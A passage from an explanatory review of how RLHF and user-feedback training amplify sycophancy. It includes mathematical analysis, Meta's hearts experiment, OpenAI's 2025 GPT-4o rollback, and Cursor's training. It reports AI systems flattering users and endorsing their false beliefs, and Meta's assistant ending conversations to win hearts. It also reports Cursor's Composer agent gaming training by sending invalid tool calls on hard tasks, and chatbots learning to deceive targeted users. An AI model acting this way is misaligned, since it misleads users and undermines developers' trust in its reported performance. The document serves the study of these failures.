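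Ratings can also miss harm that appears slowly. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day. Those with the sycophantic assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and felt increasingly understood. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of each conversation would have recorded how helpful people found it, but not their lower satisfaction with other people.

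In the Claude logs, too, users marked the assistant down when they had noticed the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the assistant had a higher share of thumbs up than average. People who still hold a false belief have not noticed the harm. Conversations in which users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values had a much lower share, and they often contained expressions of regret, such as a user wishing they had not sent a message that Claude had drafted.

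Raters' preferences can also depend on what they believe the assistant is able to do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. People will prefer the short road if they think the car drives perfectly and the long one if they doubt it. In an experiment, the team changed people's preferences by changing their beliefs about the system's abilities.

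Social proof could enter private feedback through a model's reputation, which might affect which reply users prefer as well as make them more generous towards all its replies. A programmer who has heard that an assistant is excellent at coding might prefer a bold rewrite to a cautious question, while one who has heard the opposite might prefer the question. Neither programmer would have seen a rating of either reply. Dandekar and colleagues did not test public rankings of chatbots, so the strength of this effect remains unknown.

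### When there is no settled preference to record

A more basic objection is that some ratings do not express a preference at all. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of research on surveys and decisions showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. RLHF treats all such answers as preferences.

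To see how common this is, the team searched two public datasets, both with scores from 0 to 100, for cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical items. In PRISM, which contains ratings of AI replies, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the scores differed by that much in 36% of 673 pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

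The team then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given clearly different scores to identical replies. They judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference. One person, for example, had scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In 14 others, the score seemed to depend on which consideration came to mind. One person gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Of the remaining five, four appeared to be errors and one was a real but unsettled opinion. Because the team chose these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions can't be used to estimate how many ratings overall reflect no real preference.

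Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the PluriHarms raters' inconsistency was not random, so it would not average out over many ratings. The less consistent half scored requests about 13 points lower for harm than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

That does not show that the remaining raters were right. Someone who gives every alarming request a score of 100 will look perfectly consistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for severe raters. The team also leaves open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They have stronger evidence that carelessness cannot explain all the inconsistencies, since some persisted among raters who had passed attention checks.

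Product feedback may contain fewer empty answers because rating is optional. A user who gives a greeting a thumbs up presumably felt something about it. But optional rating also makes the people who respond unrepresentative. And since users normally rate a reply only once, a developer cannot tell from the clicks alone whether the same person would give the same rating the next day.

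## Theory of how a bias in feedback grows in training

Even private ratings can favour agreement. Whether a small preference for agreement makes an assistant much more sycophantic depends on how training affects it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, analyses this mathematically. It first takes the reward as given and examines how training changes the model, then examines how raters' choices produce such a reward.

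### How training reweights replies

In RLHF, the developer maximizes the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. If training finds the exact optimum, the new model is a reweighted version of the old one. With k for the optimization pressure, which here is 1/β,

new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(k × reward) / Z

Z is the average of exp(k × reward) over the starting model's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If one reply scores a point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 2.7 at pressure k = 1 and about 55 at k = 4.

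The change in any behaviour follows from this formula:

change in how often the behaviour occurs = covariance(behaviour, exp(k × reward)) / Z

The covariance is positive, and the behaviour becomes more common, exactly when replies that show it have larger weights on average than replies that do not. This holds whether or not anyone meant to reward the behaviour.

For sycophancy, the behaviour is agreeing with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(k × reward) over the agreeing replies and m₀ the average over the corrections. Then

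new odds of agreeing = old odds × m₁ / m₀

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.5 points more than every correction. The starting odds of agreement are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. At pressure 1, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.5), or 1.65, so the odds rise to 0.71 and the model agrees 41% of the time. At pressure 4, the ratio is exp(2), or 7.39, and the model agrees 76% of the time.

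The increase also depends on how often the model accepted the false belief before training. At pressure 1, the same half-point advantage adds 11 percentage points to a starting rate of 30%, but less than one percentage point to a starting rate of 1%. A model that almost never accepts the false belief produces few agreeing replies for training to promote.

When the pressure is weak, exp(k × reward) is close to 1 + k × reward, and the result becomes simpler:

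change in agreement ≈ k × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the starting rate of agreement. The reward gap is the average reward of replies that agree with the false belief, minus the average reward of replies that correct it. In the example, the formula gives 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 10.5 percentage points, close to the exact figure of 11.4. So under weak pressure, agreement grows if the gap is positive and shrinks if it is negative.

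Strong pressure can reverse the direction, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring replies. The paper's appendix proves this with an example. In a version adapted from it, all agreeing replies score 1, three-quarters of the corrections score 0, and the remaining quarter are outstanding and score 2. The corrections average 0.5, so the reward gap is still 0.5, but strong enough pressure shifts weight from the agreeing replies to the outstanding corrections.

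| Optimization pressure | Agreement if all replies of one kind score the same | Agreement if a quarter of corrections are outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 31% |
| 4 | 76% | 3% |

The reverse can also happen if a few agreeing replies score exceptionally well. A developer who knows only the average gap can therefore predict the effect of gentle training but not the effect of aggressive training.

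Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This method uses only the order of the rewards, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect. If every agreeing reply scores slightly more than every correction, the developer keeps an agreeing reply whenever there is at least one among the N. If the model agrees 30% of the time before selection, the selected reply agrees 51% of the time with two replies and 94% with eight.

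### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if raters prefer one reply to another with probability P, the difference between their scores is ln(P / (1 − P)). Only mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can show whether raters prefer agreement. If the formula fits raters' choices exactly and the developer has unlimited data, then

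reward gap = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

where P is the chance that the agreeing reply wins. In the worked example, agreement wins 62% of comparisons, and ln(0.62/0.38) is about 0.5.

Raters can produce such a gap without sharing the user's belief if they simply find agreement kinder. Raters who do share the misconception will also favour agreement, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts.

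A bias that most raters share does not average out, even if the raters do not influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same argument about paid raters who work under stressful conditions, though they have no data yet showing that stress shifts ratings in this way.

The gap can be zero or negative even when most raters prefer agreement, because the logarithm gives heavy losses much more weight than narrow wins. A reply that loses 99% of its comparisons counts for −4.6, enough to cancel about nine replies that each win 62% of theirs.

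Suppose that four-fifths of the agreeing replies are pleasant and win 70% of their comparisons with corrections. The other fifth endorse something obviously dangerous and win only 2%. Agreement wins 56% of all comparisons, but the reward gap is

0.8 × ln(0.70/0.30) + 0.2 × ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ −0.1

Very gentle training on this reward would reduce agreement slightly. But at pressure 1, agreement would rise from 30% to 44%, because training would nearly eliminate the dangerous replies and promote the pleasant ones. If some kinds of agreement are popular, a negative average gap is therefore only weak evidence that training won't increase agreement.

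Real choices may not fit any single set of scores. For example, people might prefer A to B and B to C, but also C to A. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four replies in which the average over mixed pairs is 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also proved that the gap is positive if raters' preference for agreement is large enough compared with the reward model's error on mixed pairs.

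### Repeated training and cumulative advantage

Developers often train a new model from the last one, so a bias can grow with each round of training. If the developer in the worked example runs the training three times at pressure 1, each time starting from the previous result, each run multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.65. Agreement rises from 30% to 41%, then 54%, then 66%.

This illustrates how a bias could become entrenched and is not a forecast. It assumes that the reward gap stays at 0.5 throughout, so three runs at pressure 1 have the same effect as one run at pressure 3. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for models trained repeatedly on the outputs that users pick. When users choose among very many candidates, t rounds of this training are equivalent to one RLHF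 run at t times the pressure. With a fixed reward, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs.

In practice, the gap can change as developers collect new ratings. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that a planted bias was growing much less by the fifth round of fresh ratings, because both answers in most new pairs already showed it. However, each round restarted from the initial model.

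The growth of a feedback bias in training resembles cumulative advantage, since a small lead becomes a large one in both cases. In a market with visible votes, the lead grows because later people respond to what earlier people chose. In training, the optimizer enlarges the lead without any rater copying another.

In Pólya's urn, an option that starts with 30% of the balls still has 30% on average later on, though its share rises or falls by chance in any one run. In the worked example, agreement starts as the minority behaviour and grows every time because the reward favours it. A developer who repeated the process with separate groups of raters, which exposes lucky winners in a cultural market, would get the same result each time if the groups shared the same bias. Collecting more ratings would not help either.

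Early luck can matter again if the model changes its users' tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of repeated training so that users' preferences move towards the model's typical output after each round. If the developer trains only on outputs that users pick, any output with a large enough early advantage can take over completely and users come to prefer it, a result the team calls "winner lock-in". If the developer adds enough data from a fixed outside source, the system reaches the same outcome wherever it starts. Experiments with small image and text models supported the theory, but nobody has measured how quickly the tastes of an assistant's users drift.

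### A penalty that cancels the growth

A developer who cannot remove the bias from the ratings could subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the worked example, a penalty of λ reduces the advantage of agreeing replies from 0.5 to 0.5 − λ, so

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(k × (0.5 − λ))

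The odds stay the same when λ is 0.5. The model then agrees 30% of the time at any pressure, so the penalty stops the growth but leaves the sycophancy that was already there. In general, the penalty is

λ = ln(m₁ / m₀) / k

or zero if that is negative. The general formula matters when scores vary within each group. In the version with outstanding corrections, the penalty is only about 0.05 at pressure 1 and zero at pressure 4, although the reward gap is 0.5 throughout.

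Many other changes would also keep agreement at 30%, such as skipping the training. The paper proves that, of all these options, this penalty gives the model closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. Corrections keep the same probabilities relative to one another as under ordinary training, and so do agreeing replies. The model therefore keeps most of what it learned from the ratings.

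Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Deciding when to apply the penalty is harder, because the developer has to detect both that the user's belief is false and that the reply endorses it. A reply can endorse a belief without saying so, for example by mentioning only the evidence in its favour. Training against an imperfect detector can also teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses, which would be reward hacking.

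Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a related approach that builds the reward from a list of explicit criteria (a rubric), so that a developer can find and change the part that favours sycophancy. Even a large penalty sometimes failed with this approach, because the grader gave the more sycophantic of two replies the lower sycophancy score. Averaging several gradings would reduce such errors.

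### Reward gaps in public models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are by adding a user's opinion to factual questions. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other conversations, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the team had a language model write 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored every reply with three public reward models trained on people's choices.

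About 30–40% of prompts had a positive reward gap, and the share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times as big as the smallest. On most prompts the correction earned the higher reward, so training should make the model less sycophantic on them.

A test of this prediction used best-of-N selection on replies from a different language model. As N increased, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. Some match was likely because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the replies, but the test shows that a gap measured on one model's replies can predict the behaviour of another. In a separate comparison, a model trained with RLHF also agreed with users more often than the version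 it started from.

The 30–40% share is only a rough estimate of how often rewards favour false beliefs. The instructions to support the user also made replies more encouraging, and the team did not control for tone or length, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for that style. Some prompts also contained no false belief, such as those in which the user suggested the right answer and one that asked for the model's favourite colour.

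*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a different measure, which is how often a reward model that otherwise favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one that the user had suggested. Across five public reward models and four sets of questions, the rate ranged from 12% to 87%. In one family of models, the larger version switched less often on all four sets, so size may help more than the three-model comparison suggests. Removing the part of each model's internal representation associated with agreement significantly lowered the rate in 12 of 20 tests, but raised it from 76% to 89% in one.

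### How much of the sycophancy this explains

The theory assumes that raters prefer agreement, which holds more in some datasets than others. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how strongly replies agreed with users in three sets of human choices. The two replies often tied, but when one agreed more, people chose it 59% of the time in both Anthropic's crowdworker data and Chatbot Arena votes, close to the 62% in the worked example. They chose it 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

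Those figures include many cases where the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, raters chose the more agreeable reply 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one in Chatbot Arena, and 3 points more often in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, they chose the less agreeable reply 2 points more often. The bias the theory requires therefore seems to depend heavily on who rates the replies and what the developer asks them to judge.

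Sycophancy can also be present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied three tests of sycophancy to three small open models at each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After learning to follow instructions, the models already had at least 92% of their later score.

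This limits how much sycophancy the theory explains but does not contradict the theory, which describes how preference training changes whatever model it starts from. Some of these models also had little room to get worse. A gap of 0.5 at pressure 1 adds 11 points to a starting rate of 30% but only 3 points to a rate of 92%, about the rate one of the models had on a test of agreement with users' opinions. At least two of the three models also learned from preference data that AI systems had produced, so their results are weak evidence about training on human ratings.

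One of these models, OLMo 3, shows that sycophancy can grow without any rater choosing agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after preference training, a much larger increase than Yang and colleagues found with a different test. Yet the training data contained no clear examples of the model giving way to a mistaken user.

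In much of that data, the preferred reply came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give way. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. Sycophancy was correlated with the preferred label because the large model wrote the preferred replies. This fits the general idea that training promotes whatever accompanies a high reward, but the formula based on mixed pairs cannot explain it, because the data had no such pairs.

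The theory also assumes unlimited ratings and training that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, reward models learn from limited data and training stops short of the optimum. The measurements cover public reward models, which may differ from the larger private ones behind commercial assistants.

None of the measurements use thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. The reweighting formula applies to any reward, including one learned from clicks, but the link between raters' choices and the reward gap holds only for pairwise comparisons. The other rewards used alongside clicks can shrink the gap or reverse it. In the earlier invented example of selective clicking, flattery scored 0.4 points more than honesty. If that score had a weight of 0.3 and the other rewards were equal for both kinds of reply, the total gap would be 0.12, and one run at pressure 1 would raise flattery from 30% of replies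 to 33%.

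## Reports from deployed assistants: Meta and OpenAI

Meta and OpenAI have both described the results of training an assistant on its users' reactions, such as hearts or thumbs. Meta ran an experiment that changed only the weight given to those reactions, while OpenAI changed several parts of ChatGPT's training at once and later worked out what had probably gone wrong. Neither case shows users copying one another, because users could not see each other's reactions.

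### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs and other signals partly because people who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using Meta AI. People whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, adjusted for factors such as how many prompts each person sent on the first day. People who already like a chatbot probably both give more hearts and stay longer, so a model that attracts more hearts will not necessarily keep more users.

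The reward model predicted hearts well, although the team had counted every reply without one as a negative example. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. The team also used it to score ten versions of the assistant on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that version produced among real users.

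The reward model was much worse at judging accuracy. Users often gave hearts to factual answers that seemed correct to them, but the model could not reliably tell true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, much as Peng and colleagues found with WildChat. Filtering the training data for safety barely helped.

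The team tested whether training on unpaired replies makes a reward model less accurate. They took a public dataset of raters' choices between two replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. But a rater had judged every pair in that dataset, while Meta AI's users rarely leave a heart, so the test doesn't measure the effect of which users choose to give feedback.

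For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. They randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
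| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The 28% increase was from 0.100% of replies to 0.128%, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 37. The interval for the lower weight is about 1 to 19 more hearts per 100,000, so that result is much less certain. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts.

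The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

Users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Only at the higher weight did the team see it say goodbye turn after turn, for instance to a user typing gibberish.

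These farewells account for little of the increase in hearts. If messages containing "bye" were still about twice as likely as average to get a heart, as in the training data, raising their share from 0.7% to 2.8% of replies would increase the number of hearts by only about 2%. The other 26 percentage points most likely came from the warmer tone.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scale. The larger fall is 0.25 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that raters would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time. This is a reward model's prediction of paid raters' choices, and the team did not ask users whether the assistant had become less helpful.

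The team generally found a positive correlation between hearts and helpfulness, so the fall does not show that users gave hearts to unhelpful replies. But adding a third reward with a weight of 0.3 reduced helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 54%, so improvements in helpfulness counted for less in training. Hearts and safety, however, were negatively correlated.

The team did not measure sycophancy or test whether the assistant agreed more often with users who were wrong. A warmer tone is weak evidence that it did. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, endorsement reliably affected quality ratings, but warmth did not. One reply that Meta's reward model scored highly is affectionate but urges the user to leave a life of crime.

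### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update is better evidence about sycophancy, but much worse evidence about its cause. The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

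OpenAI also had staff try HH before release, in what it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on April 24 and finishing the next day.

Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Fortune pointed out that the new personality conflicted with OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that tells its models not to flatter users.

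On May 2, OpenAI published a longer explanation. The update had combined several changes, including ones to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.4 points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest reply is ahead by

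0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.14

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is behind:

0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04

The two cases differ only in the balance between the ratings and the primary reward, which still favours honesty. Meta's loss of helpfulness may have a similar explanation, although its new reward did not generally oppose the old one.

OpenAI is more confident about some parts of its account than others:

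| Claim | How OpenAI puts it |
|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic | Stated as fact |
| The update added a reward based on thumbs | Stated as fact |
| OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its checks before release | Stated as fact |
| The combined changes weakened the primary reward | What the company believes |
| User feedback amplified the shift towards agreement | Likely |
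| Memory made sycophancy worse | True in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI would have to train versions that differ only in the thumbs reward, as Meta did with hearts, to learn how much that reward contributed. It has not published such a comparison. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, notes that OpenAI had changed the system prompt as well as the model, so the list of changes may also be incomplete.

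Other accounts put more of the blame on feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at OpenAI examined what had gone into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI likewise said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Engineers who can see the training set-up are well placed to make this diagnosis, but it is a judgement made after the fact.

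The thumbs reward may not have been the only cause. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. If the company added the thumbs reward only in April, something else must have made GG sycophantic. But OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs feedback as part of how it normally shapes its models, so GG may have learned from that feedback in some other way.

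Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer. The cases also do not show what role feedback training played.

### Why the user trial did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI's trial with users and its automated tests gave favourable results, but some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI went ahead based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

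Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The trial was badly suited to catching sycophancy. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the product. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts those ratings. The favourable result therefore added little to what OpenAI already knew from training, and a larger trial of the same kind would have had the same bias. Han and colleagues recommend using their heart predictor to block releases that users would like less, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness,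 accuracy and safety. They add these checks because the predictor mainly captures positive tone.

It is less obvious why the public disliked a version that trial users had preferred. Users may enjoy compliments at first but tire of them with repetition, which fits OpenAI's remark that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who complained may also have been a vocal minority whose views hardly affected the trial's averages. Their complaints were public, unlike the thumbs ratings, so social proof could have helped the backlash spread. If any herding occurred in this episode, it was most likely in the backlash, but nobody has measured it.

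### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some versions to volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI did not commit in either statement to removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training. Later in 2025, it said that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

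Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a single click, but how much better depends largely on how a developer measures it. HH did well on daily return visits, so a reward based on them would have favoured it too. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study also kept rating a sycophantic assistant as more helpful over three weeks.

The clearest change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. Like the penalty Shapira and colleagues proposed, this counteracts the bias directly and does not require unbiased ratings.

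The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. Lower scores are better. In early trials with real users, the standard model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so we can't tell how often either model still flattered people. A model trained against a sycophancy score can also learn to score better without becoming less sycophantic, so the drop in live use is more reassuring than the test result if OpenAI did not judge both with the same scorer.

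User preferences still shaped GPT-5 through its router, the component that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included how often users preferred the responses, when users switched models, and measured correctness.

OpenAI also faced commercial pressure to make ChatGPT warmer. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". Users who want warmth can then have it without it being everyone's default, though people may well choose the personality that agrees with them.

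OpenAI's later documents don't show clearly whether the improvement lasted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, has no section on sycophancy, though it covers emotional reliance, a different problem. In deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users, 96.1% of replies from one of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers the two results comparable and saw no increase in such problems in its trials with real users.

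The same document describes a safer use for complaints. OpenAI built a test from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. A separate model with web access checks the new model's answers for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than its predecessor on this test. Users' flags determine which conversations enter the test, but their approval does not affect the score, so a model cannot do better by agreeing with them. The test can still miss errors that users failed to notice.

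### Choosing versions by how much people use them

A developer can leave user reactions out of the reward and still train towards them by releasing whichever version people use most. Nie and colleagues ran a live trial for every update of Meta's AI characters and for every promising change to the training method. They judged success mainly by "breadth", the share of people who use the characters in a given period, and "depth", the average amount of use among those who do.

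Depth also has a selection problem, because it can rise when lighter users leave. Suppose that 60 people chat for ten minutes a day and 40 chat for two, for an average of 6.8 minutes. If a new version drives away 20 of the lighter users, the average rises to 8 minutes although nobody is chatting for longer. Breadth would fall by 20%, so a developer needs both numbers. Even together, they don't measure whether the chatbot is good for its users.

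Live trials take time and need many users, so Meta has also tried to predict their results. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, 2026) describes a system that scores a new version's replies to a fixed set of prompts and estimates how the version would change engagement. The system scores the replies with a classifier trained to predict engagement, then adjusts the scores using the results of past trials.

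Li tested the system on 113 comparisons from eight trials run after the adjustment was final. The classifier's raw score pointed in the wrong direction in 31 comparisons, and the adjusted score in none. Engagement was thus much harder to predict than hearts, for which the raw scores closely followed the live results. Han and colleagues had warned that signals only loosely tied to particular replies, such as whether users return, would be hard to model.

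Meta uses Li's system to select among versions saved during training and to tune system prompts. The system's predictions take few resources, so a developer can compare many more versions than live trials would allow. That increases the optimization pressure towards engagement, much as Arena's AutoEval could increase it towards votes. If flattery keeps people talking, this selection will favour it even if the reward doesn't use thumb or heart reactions.

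Anthropic's data policy lets it train on conversations that users have rated, but doesn't specify whether it uses the ratings as a reward, to pick examples, or only to identify what needs fixing.

### Coding assistants

Cursor has gone further than either company in training directly on what users do. Jackson and colleagues train Tab, Cursor's autocomplete feature, with a method called policy gradient. The model's suggestions vary somewhat at random, and training makes the ones that earned a reward more likely and the others less likely. The calculation is valid only for suggestions made by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect the data for the next step. Each round takes one and a half to two hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, enough to make this practical.

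The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to dismiss. A model could also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only trivial edits, but Cursor's full reward accounts for the size of each suggestion, which should discourage this.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files and runs commands by sending requests called tool calls, which must be correctly formatted. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. The team fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

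How a developer handles missing feedback can therefore matter as much as the feedback itself. When Cursor ignored cases without a usable result, its model learned to produce more of them. Meta counted every reply without a heart as a negative, and its model learned to produce replies typical of the moments when people leave hearts.

Cursor also runs each new version through a fixed set of coding tests before releasing it. OpenAI lacked this kind of independent check for sycophancy in April 2025. Such checks are easier to build for code, because a program can often determine whether the result works.

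For edit suggestions in Copilot, its coding assistant, GitHub instead trained the model first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model as the judge. The judge applies written criteria for correctness and readability, which GitHub revises as it finds new kinds of unhelpful suggestion. Because the reward comes from the judge rather than from clicks, programmers' habits cannot distort it directly, but any mistake in the criteria or the judge will.

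Cursor prefers real users because it considers people much harder to simulate than the computers they work on. With real users, however, it is difficult to repeat an experiment with only one thing changed, or to learn how someone would have judged a reply if they had known it was wrong.

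## Training runs with simulated users

Researchers have language models play the users because companies rarely publish what happens when they change one part of the feedback and train again, and because rewarding a chatbot for misleading real patients would be unethical. The researchers can choose how the simulated users react, repeat the training over many rounds, and check each new version for harm. How far the results apply to people depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

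### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots in four settings on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

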